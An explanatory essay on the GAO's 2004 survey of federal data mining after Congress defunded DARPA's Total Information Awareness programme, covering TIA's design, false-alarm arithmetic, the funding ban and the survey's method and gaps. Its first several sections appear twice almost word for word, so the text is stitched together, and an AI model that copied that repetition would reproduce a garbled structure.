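# The GAO's 2004 survey of federal data mining after Total Information Awareness

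## Total Information Awareness, its defunding and the request for a count

In May 2004 the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit and investigative arm of the US Congress, published a survey of data mining across the federal government. GAO's *Data Mining* (2004) lists 199 efforts that 52 agencies were running or planning, 122 of them involving personal information. GAO defined data mining as using database technology and statistics to uncover hidden patterns and infer rules that predict future results. Eight months earlier, Congress had cut off money for Total Information Awareness (TIA), a research programme for detecting terrorist plots by searching across many databases. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, ran TIA. Judging whether the survey can show that similar work went on elsewhere first requires knowing what TIA was and exactly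 what Congress forbade.

### What TIA was for

DARPA set up its Information Awareness Office in January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks, with John Poindexter as director. Poindexter, a retired vice admiral, had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser. American RadioWorks' *John Poindexter* describes him as a leading figure in the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales in the 1980s.

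Poindexter laid out the plan at a DARPA conference in August 2002. He told the audience that intelligence agencies now had to find thousands of people whose names and whereabouts they did not always know, and compared this to finding submarines in a noisy ocean. In *Overview of the Information Awareness Office* (2002), he argued that people who plan attacks must engage in transactions, which leave traces. He called the records of these transactions the "transaction space" and wanted to mine it. Government Executive's *Terrorist-tracking tools* (2002) gave credit card purchases, pilot's licences and science degrees as examples. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Mining and Homeland Security* (2008) added passport and visa applications, car rentals, driver's licence renewals, criminal records and airline tickets. Government offices hold some of these records and private companies hold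 the rest.

DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) gives the fullest account of how the system would work. A "red team" of experienced analysts would write scenarios for attacks on the United States. They would then work out what the attackers had to do beforehand and what transactions this would involve, such as buying airline tickets to scout a site, paying for specialised training or buying materials for a bomb. Intelligence analysts would search the databases open to their agencies for that pattern of transactions, trace links to other information, and write up competing explanations of what they had found. Other groups would estimate what each explanation meant for possible future attacks and prepare options for a decision-maker. DARPA stressed that analysts would search for patterns predicted in advance, not for anything that merely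 looked unusual.

In 2003 Total Information Awareness (TIA) was still mostly a plan. In the narrow sense, TIA was the project that joined together components from other programmes in Poindexter's office, with a proposed budget of about $54 million over three years. One of those programmes, Genisys, was supposed to let analysts query many separate databases without knowing where the information was stored. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*, from March 2003, traced the conflicting cost figures in the press to the use of the name for both the integration project and the office's programmes as a whole. The integration project had $10 million for fiscal 2003, while all the office's programmes together came to $137.5 million. Congress faced the same ambiguity when it had to define what it was banning.

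DARPA planned to hand the finished tools to other agencies rather than operate the system itself. Nine military and intelligence bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA, had already agreed to join an experimental network. DARPA affirmed that the tests used only artificial data or intelligence that the government already held lawfully. The Congressional Research Service noted, however, that the Army test site worked with information about US persons that existing rules let intelligence agencies hold.

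### Known suspects and unknown ones

An investigator who already has a name can look up that person's flights, payments and associates. In a pattern-based search, the analyst starts instead from a profile of behaviour and searches a whole population's records for people who fit it. GAO's survey made the same distinction, between information about a specific individual and information about "unknown individuals whose behavior or characteristics fit a specific pattern". TIA involved both kinds of search. Its link-discovery software could start from someone already under suspicion, but DARPA described warnings about unknown individuals and groups as the more important use.

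A pattern-based search necessarily covers people whom nobody has reason to suspect. An outside committee appointed by the Pentagon to advise on TIA, chaired by Newton Minow, objected to this in 2004. CBS News reported the committee's view that broad searches of such citizens' records threaten basic protections in the Bill of Rights.

There is also a statistical difficulty, which an illustrative example with invented numbers makes clear. Suppose that 3,000 plotters live in a population of 300 million, and that a test is right 99% of the time, so that it flags 99% of the plotters and clears 99% of everyone else. Then

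$$\text{plotters flagged} = 0.99 \times 3{,}000 = 2{,}970$$

$$\text{innocent people flagged} = 0.01 \times 299{,}997{,}000 \approx 3{,}000{,}000$$

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} \approx \frac{2{,}970}{3{,}002{,}940} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

Innocent people outnumber plotters by about 100,000 to one, so even if a test wrongly flagged only 1% of the innocent, wrong flags would far outnumber correct ones. For half the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000.

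Computer scientists made this argument while TIA was still funded. USACM, the US public policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, doubted that the programme could prevent terrorism and asked for an independent review. In a January 2003 letter to two senators, its co-chairs gave a similar figure of about 3 million false alarms a year from a highly accurate system applied to the whole country. The Congressional Research Service considered a case with far better odds. It assumed that DARPA had already narrowed the search to a million transactions, 5,000 of them by terrorists, and that the tools caught 30% of the terrorists and wrongly flagged 30% of the rest. Investigators would then have to check 300,000 leads to find 1,500 terrorists, or 200 leads for each one.

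DARPA thought the worry exaggerated, because the system would tag a suspect only after several different checks. The arithmetic partly supports this. In the example above, a second 99% test with independent errors would leave about 30,000 innocent people and 2,940 plotters, and a third would leave only 300 innocent people. But I expect the errors would often not be independent. A farmer who is learning to fly and buys a lot of fertiliser may fail several checks for the same innocent reason. Linking databases can also compound mistakes in the records, which makes the problem worse.

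## Total Information Awareness, its defunding and the request for a count

In May 2004 the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit and investigative arm of the US Congress, published a survey of data mining across the federal government. GAO's *Data Mining* (2004) lists 199 efforts that 52 agencies were running or planning, of which 122 involved personal information. GAO defined data mining as using database technology and statistics to uncover hidden patterns and infer rules that predict future results. Eight months earlier, Congress had defunded Total Information Awareness (TIA), a research programme for detecting terrorist plots by searching across many databases. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, ran TIA. Judging whether the survey shows that similar work went on elsewhere first requires knowing what TIA was and exactly what Congress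 forbade.

### What TIA was for

DARPA set up its Information Awareness Office in January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks, with John Poindexter as director. Poindexter, a retired vice admiral, had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser. According to American RadioWorks' *John Poindexter*, he was a leading figure in the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales in the 1980s.

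Poindexter laid out the plan at a DARPA conference in August 2002. He told the audience that intelligence agencies now had to find thousands of people whose names and whereabouts they did not always know, which he compared to finding submarines in a noisy ocean. In *Overview of the Information Awareness Office*, Poindexter (2002) argued that people who plan attacks must engage in transactions that leave traces. He wanted to mine the records of these transactions, which he called the "transaction space". Government Executive's *Terrorist-tracking tools* (2002) gave credit card purchases, pilot's licences and science degrees as examples. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Mining and Homeland Security* (2008) added passport and visa applications, car rentals, driver's licence renewals, criminal records and airline tickets. Government offices hold some of these records and private companies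 hold the rest.

DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) describes how the system would work. A "red team" of experienced analysts would imagine attacks on the United States and write a scenario for each. They would then work out what the attackers would have to do beforehand and what transactions this would involve, such as buying airline tickets to scout a site, paying for specialised training or buying materials for a bomb. Intelligence analysts would search the databases open to their agencies for the pattern these transactions formed, trace links to other information, and write up competing explanations of what they found. Other groups would estimate what each explanation meant for possible future attacks and prepare options for a decision-maker. DARPA stressed that analysts would search for patterns predicted in advance, not for anything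 that merely looked unusual.

In 2003 TIA was still mostly a plan. In the narrow sense, TIA was the project to combine components from other programmes in Poindexter's office, with a proposed budget of about $54 million over three years. One of those programmes, Genisys, aimed to let analysts query many separate databases without knowing where the information was stored. The name was also used for the office's programmes as a whole, and the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*, from March 2003, traced the conflicting cost figures in the press to this double meaning. The integration project had $10 million for fiscal 2003, while all the office's programmes together came to $137.5 million. Congress faced the same ambiguity when it had to define what it was banning.

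DARPA planned to hand the finished tools to other agencies rather than operate the system itself. Nine military and intelligence bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA, had already agreed to join an experimental network. DARPA affirmed that the tests used only artificial data or intelligence that the government already held lawfully. The Congressional Research Service noted, however, that the Army test site worked with information about US persons that existing rules let intelligence agencies hold.

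### Known suspects and unknown ones

An investigator who already has a name can check that person's flights, payments and associates. In a pattern-based search, the analyst instead starts from a profile of behaviour and searches the records of a whole population for people who fit it. GAO made the same distinction in its survey, between information about a specific individual and information about "unknown individuals whose behavior or characteristics fit a specific pattern". TIA involved both kinds of search. Its link-discovery software could start from someone already under suspicion, but DARPA described warnings about unknown individuals and groups as the more important use.

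A pattern-based search necessarily covers people whom nobody has reason to suspect. An outside committee that the Pentagon appointed to advise on TIA, chaired by Newton Minow, objected to this in 2004. CBS News reported the committee's view that broad searches of such citizens' records threaten basic protections in the Bill of Rights.

There is also a statistical difficulty, which an illustrative example with invented numbers makes clear. Suppose that 3,000 plotters live in a population of 300 million, and that a test is right 99% of the time, so that it flags 99% of the plotters and clears 99% of everyone else. Then

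$$\text{plotters flagged} = 0.99 \times 3{,}000 = 2{,}970$$

$$\text{innocent people flagged} = 0.01 \times 299{,}997{,}000 \approx 3{,}000{,}000$$

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} \approx \frac{2{,}970}{3{,}002{,}940} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

Innocent people outnumber plotters by about 100,000 to one, so a test that wrongly flags even 1% of them produces far more false flags than correct ones. For half the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000.

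Computer scientists made this argument while TIA was still running. USACM, the US public policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, doubted that the programme could prevent terrorism and asked for an independent review. In a letter to two senators in January 2003, its co-chairs estimated a similar figure, about 3 million false alarms a year from a highly accurate system applied to the whole country. The Congressional Research Service worked through a hypothetical example with far better odds. It assumed that DARPA had already narrowed the search to a million transactions, with 5,000 terrorists among them, and that the tools identified 30% of the terrorists and wrongly flagged 30% of the rest. Investigators would then have to check 300,000 leads to find 1,500 terrorists, or 200 leads for each one.

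DARPA thought the worry was exaggerated because the system would tag a suspect only after several different checks. The arithmetic partly supports this. In the example above, a second 99% test with independent errors would leave about 30,000 innocent people and 2,940 plotters, and a third would leave only 300 innocent people. But the errors often would not be independent. A farmer who is learning to fly and buys a lot of fertiliser may fail several checks for the same innocent reason. Linking databases can also compound mistakes in the records.

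DARPA also could not refine its tests against many known cases, as card companies do with fraud, because terrorist attacks are too few and too unlike one another. That is presumably why it relied on red teams to imagine attacks. In May 2003 DARPA told Congress that research on false alarms was only beginning and had no results yet.

### How Congress turned against the programme

The public argument was mostly about privacy. The newspaper columnist William Safire called TIA a "super-snoop's dream", as the civil-liberties group ACLU recalled in 2003. Poindexter's past added to the opposition, as did the office's logo, which showed an all-seeing eye on top of a pyramid, overlooking the globe.

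Officials also gave different accounts of who would use the system. In November 2002 Edward Aldridge, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, suggested that the tools would go to intelligence and law enforcement agencies to use against domestic terrorism. Paul McHale, an assistant secretary of defense, told a House panel in March 2003 that he expected civilian law enforcement to operate them. But DARPA's director insisted to the Pentagon's auditors that the agency was not developing a system for domestic law enforcement. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) found no privacy violation but faulted DARPA for skipping a privacy impact assessment, which the auditors considered prudent even though no firm rule required one.

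In January 2003 Senator Russ Feingold and others introduced a bill for a moratorium on data mining at the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. In February Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden, which gave the administration 90 days to submit a detailed report on TIA or lose the funding. The amendment also required specific approval from Congress before any agency deployed TIA tools, with exceptions for military operations overseas and foreign intelligence on non-US persons. DARPA delivered its report on 20 May and changed the programme's name to Terrorism Information Awareness, explaining that the old name had made people think of dossiers on US citizens.

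In July the House passed a defence spending bill that limited only the deployment of TIA, in a clause printed in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). The Senate's version also stopped money for research and development, according to a Wired News story summarised in UMSL's *Data Mining*. It then emerged that Poindexter's office was also paying for a website where people could bet on terrorist strikes. Wyden said this gave him another reason to press for the end of TIA. Poindexter left DARPA on 12 August, and in September negotiators from the two chambers sided with the Senate.

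The Pentagon's advisory committee later called TIA "a flawed effort to achieve worthwhile ends", as quoted in ASIS International's *Digging Deeper into Data Mining* (2004). The committee blamed DARPA's apparent insensitivity to privacy and its unclear, inconsistent descriptions of the programme.

### What section 8131 forbade

The ban is section 8131 of the Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004, which became law on 30 September 2003. The section works by withholding money, which appropriations acts provide. Some press accounts mistakenly call the law an authorization act, the kind that sets up or continues programmes. Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) has the same wording for the section as the enacted text, U.S. Congress' *108th Congress Public Law 87*.

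Subsection (a) of Section 8131 opens by barring any agency from committing funds "in this or any other Act" to the Terrorism Information Awareness Program, so the Pentagon could not pay for it from another budget. The ban covers only that named programme. Section 8131 contains no general rule against data mining or pattern-based search, so an agency with an unrelated system could keep using it.

The same subsection exempts a programme of "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", funded through the National Foreign Intelligence Program, the budget for national intelligence work. A classified annex describes the tools, so the public text does not show what they were. But they would hardly have needed an exception to the ban on TIA if they had been unrelated to it, and the Congressional Research Service later read the clause as letting unspecified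 parts of TIA continue on the classified budget.

Subsection (b) lets agencies deploy the excepted tools only in lawful military operations outside the United States, or in lawful foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who are not US citizens. Since foreign intelligence work needs to meet only one of those last two conditions, the wording could allow such work inside the United States if every target is a non-citizen. The subsection restricts only deployment and implementation, so research on the tools could go ahead.

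Subsection (c) defines "Terrorism Information Awareness Program" broadly. The term covers the programme under either of its names and "any successor program", whether funded by DARPA or by "any other Department or element of the Federal Government". It also covers the individual components that DARPA developed. Under this wording, a component moved to another agency and renamed would still be banned unless it came under the exception. The section does not define "successor", which leaves much room for argument about whether the ban covers later programmes with similar aims.

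In an attached explanatory statement, the negotiators ordered the immediate closure of the Information Awareness Office but let DARPA keep four of its projects: two on wargaming, one on early signs of biological attack, and one on processing foreign speech and text. They found that these were "not components of TIA for the purposes of section 8131". DARPA's earlier budget papers had linked some of this work to TIA, and the Inspector General counted three of the four projects as originally part of it, so whether a project counted as a component depended partly on how Congress chose to classify it. The negotiators also confirmed that the intelligence budget could still pay for the excepted kinds of tools.

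Wyden was more categorical, saying "The lights are out" in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003). The Inspector General described the section as ending funding for "the majority" of TIA's components, which fits the text better. Reporters later traced some of the remaining projects to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), an intelligence research office housed at the NSA.

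### Akaka's request

Senator Daniel Akaka, a Hawaii Democrat, requested the survey. He was the senior minority member of a Senate subcommittee on financial management, the budget and international security. Route Fifty's *Data use vs. privacy* (2004) reported that he made the request after the row over TIA. At a House hearing before GAO began its work, Representative Adam Putnam announced a series of hearings on data mining and noted concerns about its effect on privacy.

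Akaka's request went well beyond TIA, asking GAO to identify and describe the data-mining systems and activities that federal agencies were operating or planning, for any purpose. A second report would examine selected efforts in depth, and his spokesman told Route Fifty that Akaka would not draft legislation until that report arrived. The TIA dispute still influenced the first report, whose background section discusses searches for unknown people who might fit a terrorist profile. That section uses MATRIX, a database that police in five states were sharing, as its example rather than TIA.

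GAO worked on the survey from May 2003 to April 2004 and released it on 27 May 2004. When the auditors started, DARPA was just delivering its report to Congress and TIA still had its funding. Section 8131 became law more than four months into their work, so the survey was not designed to check compliance with the ban. GAO's stated objective remained to identify and describe data-mining efforts, and it did not test whether any of them was a successor to TIA. The survey also left out classified data mining, as Nextgov's *Where oh where does all the data go?* (2004) pointed out, and the tools that Congress had exempted were in a classified annex.

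## How GAO counted 199 data-mining efforts

Before 2004 nobody had published an authoritative estimate of how much data mining the federal government did, according to the New York Times story *Survey Finds U.S. Agencies Engaged in 'Data Mining'* (2004). GAO produced one, a count of 199 efforts, by asking the agencies themselves, and most of the count's strengths and weaknesses come from that method.

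### From a definition to an inventory

The auditors began by defining "data mining", a term they considered ambiguous. Some experts use it to include data warehousing, which means copying records from several systems into one store for analysis. GAO searched the technical literature and built its definition from the terms that appeared most often. The Congressional Research Service used a similar definition, the discovery of "previously unknown, valid patterns and relationships in large data sets", but GAO's also required prediction.

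One Interior Department entry fits GAO's definition well. The department's Minerals Management Service mined its database of oil and gas leases and found that leases with six or more producing wells in one year are almost never abandoned in the next. Nobody had to suspect this pattern in advance, and it helps predict which leases companies will soon give up. The same database showed that accidents peak on Thursday mornings.

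GAO gave its definition of data mining to the chief information officers, or officials in similar posts, of 128 departments and agencies and asked whether they had any data mining in operation or planned. It counted many bureaus, such as the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, separately from their parent departments. Officials at 52 agencies reported efforts and those at 69 reported none. Seven agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, did not respond, which made the response rate 95%. The auditors gave the 69 another chance to report efforts and sent follow-up letters to agencies that had not answered.

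The auditors then telephoned the manager of each reported system for a structured interview, with the same questions and answer choices for everyone. They asked about the system's purpose and size, and whether it used personal information, data from private companies or data from other federal agencies. GAO compiled the answers by agency and sent them back to the chief information officers to check. Homeland Security never responded, so GAO included the department's 14 entries in the report unchecked.

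For the other agencies, the auditors reviewed a random selection of the methods officials had used to verify their entries. They judged the methods reasonable and concluded that they could rely on the data. GAO's account of its method does not mention auditors examining any of the systems themselves.

The auditors also compiled a list of federal data-mining efforts from technical literature and periodicals and compared it with what the agencies had reported. If an agency had not reported an effort on the list, the auditors contacted its chief information officer and added the effort only if that official agreed. This was the only step that used evidence from outside the agencies.

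The Wired News story reprinted in KDnuggets' *GAO Report* (2004) reported that the survey left out all classified work, but the New York Times story reported that it left out only "most". GAO's description of its method contains no rule about classified work, so officials may have differed over whether to report a classified system.

### What the agencies reported

Of the 199 efforts, 131 were operational and 68 were planned. GAO reported how many efforts served each of the six most common purposes, and gave a separate breakdown for the 122 efforts that involved personal information. The remaining figures come from adding up the entries in the inventory, the tables that list every effort.

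| Purpose | All efforts | Efforts with personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Improving service or performance | 65 | 33 |
| Detecting fraud, waste and abuse | 24 | 24 |
| Analysing scientific and research information | 23 | 1 |
| Managing human resources | 17 | 15 |
| Detecting criminal activities or patterns | 15 | 15 |
| Analysing intelligence and detecting terrorist activities | 14 | 10 |
| Increasing tax compliance | 8 | 7 |
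| All other purposes | 33 | 17 |
| Total | 199 | 122 |

The six main purposes account for 158 of the 199 efforts. The other 41 include the eight on tax compliance, ten on safety (such as analyzing car crashes), and six on financial management. The rest serve various purposes, such as monitoring the blood supply and measuring military readiness.

The one-page summary at the front of GAO's report mistakenly lists scientific research as one of the primary purposes of the 122 efforts involving personal information. GAO's chart of those efforts does not show science among the top six purposes, and the inventory contains only one scientific effort that involves personal information, a planned Food and Drug Administration tool for assessing the safety of medicines.

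Many of the efforts mine data unrelated to people's behaviour. The Navy mines data on every ship part ordered since the 1980s to calculate failure rates, which helps it replace parts sooner and keep ships in service. NASA, which accounts for 21 of the 23 scientific efforts, planned a system to find rare, small events in large sets of earth science data.

Other efforts search files on individuals. The Department of Education compares its student aid applicants with the Social Security Administration's death records to catch people who apply in a dead person's name or commit similar fraud. The Drug Enforcement Administration's TOLLS database holds the numbers, times and lengths of telephone calls from court-approved wiretaps, and investigators mine it for patterns that may give them new leads on drug trafficking. Such a search begins with a person or telephone line already under investigation,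 but the records would also cover the other party to each call. TOLLS therefore falls somewhere between looking up a known suspect and the pattern-based search that made TIA controversial.

GAO counted 54 efforts that used or would use private-sector data, such as credit reports and credit card transactions, and 36 of these involved personal information. It also counted 77 efforts that used data from other federal agencies, such as student loan applications, bank account numbers and taxpayer identification numbers, and 46 of these involved personal information. Some efforts appear in both counts.

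Of the nine fraud efforts that use private-sector data, seven monitor transactions on purchase or travel cards that federal employees use for official business. The State Department, for example, uses a Citibank reporting system to look for misuse of the cards its employees use to buy supplies. This is still personal information from a private company, but an employer checking its own accounts raises much weaker privacy objections than a search through the general public's purchases.

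### Problems with the count

Many of the entries do not fit GAO's definition. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed a process for reviewing any benefit payment above a certain dollar threshold, which applies a preset rule and does not require discovering a pattern. The Food and Drug Administration listed a search engine that shows how alike two drug names look and sound, and NASA listed a planned search tool for one of its research centres, which it describes as "Google for Goddard". Several agencies listed warehouses of payroll or personnel records. These can be useful for finding trends, but some descriptions mention only storing and reporting data.

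GAO was reassured that the chief information officers found the definition sufficient to identify their agencies' efforts, but the inventory suggests that they applied it very differently. Five regional offices of the Food and Nutrition Service each have an entry for monitoring grant holders. Yet the Social Security Administration, the Census Bureau and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which all keep records on a large part of the population, reported no data mining. They may have been right, but I suspect that some officials read the definition more strictly than others. If so, the survey overcounts some agencies' efforts and undercounts others', and there is no way to tell from it which error is larger.

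The unit of counting adds to the difficulty. An effort can be a system built for data mining or an activity that mines another system's database. Homeland Security's payroll database for Customs staff sits inside a larger workforce database, and each counts as one effort. Education's Central Processing System, which holds more than 13 million applications for student aid, also counts as one effort, as does one regional office's monitoring of food-benefit funds. The interviewers had asked about size, but the inventory has no column for it, so nobody can use the total to estimate how many records the government was mining or how many people they covered.

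Agencies described the purposes of their own efforts, and the labels are imprecise. The Internal Revenue Service's Electronic Fraud Detection System, which rates tax returns for possible fraud, appears under improving service or performance. Education's Central Processing System appears under fraud, although it is described as mining data for demographic trends. A planned Department of Energy tool for finding "criminal or terrorist activities" in intelligence databases appears under crime. This matters for any comparison with TIA because the 14 efforts labelled as intelligence or counterterrorism are not necessarily all the efforts with that aim.

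GAO also made a small error in counting the efforts by purpose. The inventory lists a Patent and Trademark Office effort to project spending on salaries and benefits under human resources. The office is part of the Commerce Department, but Commerce's row in the summary table of purposes is empty. Adding the missing entry would raise the human resources total from 17 to 18, and 16 of those efforts would involve personal information. The overall total of 199 already includes the Patent and Trademark Office effort.

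Some of the answers on personal information are more surprising. The Navy has a time and attendance database for 3,000 mariners, which lets managers see what people were doing at a particular time. The Defense Commissary Agency, which runs grocery stores for military families, mines its sales data partly to find out whether cashiers are honest. Both entries are marked "No" for personal information, although GAO's definition covers anything associated with an individual. The Environmental Protection Agency's warehouse of drinking-water data is marked "Yes". It could hold the names of people who run water systems, but the description does not explain the answer. I would therefore treat 122 as a rough figure.

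These problems hardly affect the broad finding that data mining was common and mostly served administrative or scientific purposes, but they make small differences between agencies or categories unreliable. They also limit what anyone can infer about privacy from the count, since an effort that used only people's ages counted the same as one that used their names, bank accounts and criminal records.

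GAO drew no conclusions about whether the efforts were lawful, effective or harmful, and it made no recommendations. It wrote that "more work is needed to shed light on the privacy implications", and left that work to its second report, an August 2005 audit of five efforts.

### How people read the survey

In a letter to Akaka dated 26 May 2004, the day before the report's release, the ACLU (2004), the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) thanked him for requesting it. They considered the report important because it showed that data mining was widespread in government and documented how far agencies relied on private companies' data. The groups argued that companies have commercial reasons to record what their customers do, so access to those records could greatly increase the government's power to monitor people.

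The survey supports both of the groups' factual points, at least if "widespread" means that about two-fifths of the agencies had or planned some data mining. The groups also thought the survey showed how little the government had done to update its oversight, but this went beyond the evidence because GAO had not studied the oversight of these efforts.

James Dempsey, executive director of the Center for Democracy and Technology, went further in Nextgov's *GAO*, saying that the results "prove that we need new laws". He argued that agencies were combining complex data mining with commercial data, while no rules prevented abuse or let individuals challenge the results. He told the New York Times that private companies often face stricter standards, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act limits what they may do with personal financial data. The survey supports his case for new laws only by showing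 that many agencies were doing the kind of work such laws would cover.

His organisation had already proposed some safeguards with the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. KDnuggets reported that the two groups wanted companies to hide people's identities when sharing data with the authorities, so that officials would not receive information about people who were not suspects. They also wanted government systems to restrict who could see the data and keep logs that would reveal misuse.

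Press coverage tended to make the findings sound more alarming. *GAO Report Reveals Rampant Federal Data Mining* (Carlson, 2004), in the trade magazine eWeek, described data mining as "alive and thriving" after TIA ended, though it also mentioned the many projects for managing staff and improving performance. Government Executive's *Survey finds data mining widespread among agencies* wrongly stated in its opening that agencies had "199 similar efforts" to TIA, when the 199 include data mining on the Navy's spare parts and NASA's pictures of the sun.

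Reporters also misread the figures on personal information. Nextgov wrote that all 122 efforts used personal information from companies and other agencies. But GAO counted only 36 efforts that used personal information from companies and 46 that used it from other agencies, which makes 82 at most. According to the inventory, nearly 60 of the 122 used neither source and relied on the agency's own records. The New York Times reported that at least 122 efforts used identifying information, such as names and Social Security numbers, but GAO's category also includes details such as age and education that may not identify anyone. More than a quarter of the 122 were also only planned.

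When the report was released, Akaka complained that the government shared Americans' personal information "to an astonishing degree", according to Government Executive. But he also acknowledged that "not all data mining is necessarily invasive", Nextgov reported in July, though he still wanted policies and safeguards for the efforts that used personal information. Barry Steinhardt of the ACLU similarly accepted, in an ACLU press release, that statistical analysis was not itself the problem, but he objected to systems that collect information on innocent people's private activities and scan it for suspicious patterns. The inventory is a poor guide to which systems do this, and Steinhardt admitted that his group could learn only so much from its short descriptions.

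Eric Sinrod, a partner at the law firm Duane Morris, urged the Senate in a USA Today column not to take the report at face value and to find out whether data mining had harmed anyone. Bob Barr, a former Republican congressman, told The Washington Times (2004) that TIA was "not dead, only renamed and resurfaced elsewhere", a claim he had been making since Congress cut off its funding.

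## Whether TIA-like work continued outside DARPA

The inventory is the obvious place to test Barr's claim that TIA had resurfaced elsewhere. TIA was meant to fight terrorism by searching personal information from private companies and many government agencies. GAO recorded each effort's purpose and whether it used personal information, private-sector data, or data from other federal agencies, so a reader can filter the tables for all four features.

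GAO did not publish this combination, and the tally here comes from going through its tables. Of the 199 efforts, 14 had the purpose of analysing intelligence and detecting terrorist activities. Ten of those used or would use personal information:

| Effort | Agency | Status | Private-sector data | Other agencies' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verity K2 Enterprise | Defense Intelligence Agency | Operational | Yes | Yes |
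| Foreign Terrorist Tracking Task Force Activity | FBI | Operational | Yes | Yes |
| Case Management Data Mart | Homeland Security | Operational | Yes | Yes |
| Incident Data Mart | Homeland Security | Planned | Yes | Yes |
| Analyst Notebook I2 | Homeland Security | Operational | Yes | No |
| PATHFINDER | Defense Intelligence Agency | Operational | No | Yes |
| Insight Smart Discovery | Defense Intelligence Agency | Planned | No | Yes |
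| Investigative Data Warehouse | FBI | Operational | No | Yes |
| Intelligence Community Data Marts | FBI | Planned | No | Yes |
| Project Strikeback | Education | Operational | No | Yes |

Five of the ten used private-sector data, and four of those five also used data from other agencies. These four, at the top of the table, match TIA on every feature GAO recorded.

### What the closest matches did

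Verity K2 Enterprise searched the internet and intelligence agencies' data for foreign terrorists and for Americans with links to terrorism abroad. The entry does not specify whether analysts started with a suspect's name or with a profile.

The FBI's task force tried to keep foreign terrorists out of the United States. It combined data from the FBI, Homeland Security and public sources in one database and mined it for evidence of unlawful entry, to support deportations and prosecutions. The public sources included court records and the commercial service LexisNexis, according to *U.S. Government Still Mining Data*. GAO audited this effort the following year.

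The two Homeland Security entries are data marts, which are databases built for one kind of analysis. The Case Management Data Mart helped officials manage law enforcement cases by reviewing their caseloads, progress and relationships to one another. Most of that sounds administrative. The planned Incident Data Mart would search logs of incidents such as traffic tickets, drug arrests and firearm possession for patterns, including "any type of unusual activity". Of the four entries, it comes nearest to a pattern-based search. It was in one respect less restricted than TIA, since DARPA had said its analysts would look only for patterns they had predicted in advance. But a log of police incidents covers far less of a person's life than the purchase and travel records that Poindexter wanted to mine.

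GAO did not record whether an effort was pattern-based, the feature that set TIA apart, so the filter selects efforts by their aims and data, not their method. Only one of the 14 descriptions mentions prediction. It describes a Navy programme that analysed container shipping for signs of terrorism and smuggling. The Navy reported that the programme used no personal information.

The filter also excludes some plausible candidates. The FBI's Investigative Data Warehouse let agents search many sources through one interface "to uncover terrorist and criminal activities and relationships". Its purpose was close to that of Genisys, the TIA project for querying many databases at once, but the filter excludes it because the FBI reported no private-sector data in it. The filter excludes PATHFINDER for the same reason, even though its description mentions rapid analysis of "government and private sector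 databases". If that description is right and the "No" for private-sector data is a mistake, there are five close matches.

The ACLU made its own list, also of four, on the day the report was released, but only Verity K2 and the Case Management Data Mart are on both lists. The other two on the ACLU's list were PATHFINDER and Analyst Notebook I2. The ACLU thought all four appeared to be "dragnets on the general population", but the report's entries don't support a claim that strong. For example, the full description of Analyst Notebook I2 is "Correlates events and people to specific information".

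### Project Strikeback

*Studying Students* (McGann, 2006) describes how Project Strikeback used student aid records. After September 11, investigators believed that identity theft and fraud had helped pay for the attacks. The FBI gave the Education Department's inspector general fewer than 1,000 names, and agents ran these through a database that covered about 14 million student aid applicants each year. They sent back personal details, including addresses, Social Security numbers and driver's licence numbers. The inventory describes the project as comparing Education Department and FBI data "for anomalies", which sounds instead like a search through student records for suspicious patterns.

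The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Had Student Data Searched* reported that an FBI spokesman insisted the bureau had asked only for the records of people already under investigation. It also described them as witnesses or subjects of terrorism investigations, so some may not have been suspects. Either way, Strikeback started from names, so it was a large set of lookups and lacked the feature that made TIA controversial.

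It was also nearly dormant by the time GAO listed it as operational. Most of the searches took place in 2001 and 2002. The inspector general's office spent fewer than 600 hours on the project, including fewer than 50 in its last four years, the Sun Journal reported. The department closed it in June 2006, ten days after student journalists interviewed the official in charge, saying that agents had hardly been using it. McGann found no record of the department referring a terrorism case for prosecution while the project ran. The FBI would not say whether the names had led to any investigations of its own.

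Lookups can still raise privacy problems. An FBI agent who wanted a student's aid forms from a school would have needed a court order, but the department released the same kind of information under an exemption for criminal investigations. Some scholars also doubt that the two kinds of search are so distinct. Taipale (2007), whose work on data mining GAO had cited, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the contrast was a "generally false dichotomy". This objection has some merit, because analysts who follow links from a suspect to associates, and then to their associates, soon reach people whom nobody suspected. But none of the reporting suggests that Strikeback went that far.

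### Who and what the survey missed

The agencies most likely to have taken over parts of TIA are missing from the inventory. The CIA, the NSA and the Army were among the seven that did not respond. The CIA and the NSA had agreed to join TIA's experimental network, and the Army ran a test site for it. ARDA, the research office that later reporting identified as TIA's new home, was not on GAO's list of agencies to survey. It was based at NSA headquarters, so the NSA's failure to respond probably left ARDA out as well. Dempsey told The Washington Times that the report had probably left out some programmes.

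DARPA told GAO that it had no data mining in operation or planned. This is odd because TIA was still funded during the first four months of GAO's work. DARPA may have replied after the programme closed, or it may not have counted research on new tools as data mining, though NASA did and listed a good deal of it. GAO surveyed the agency that ran TIA, yet its report never mentions the programme. The same method was unlikely to find a renamed version.

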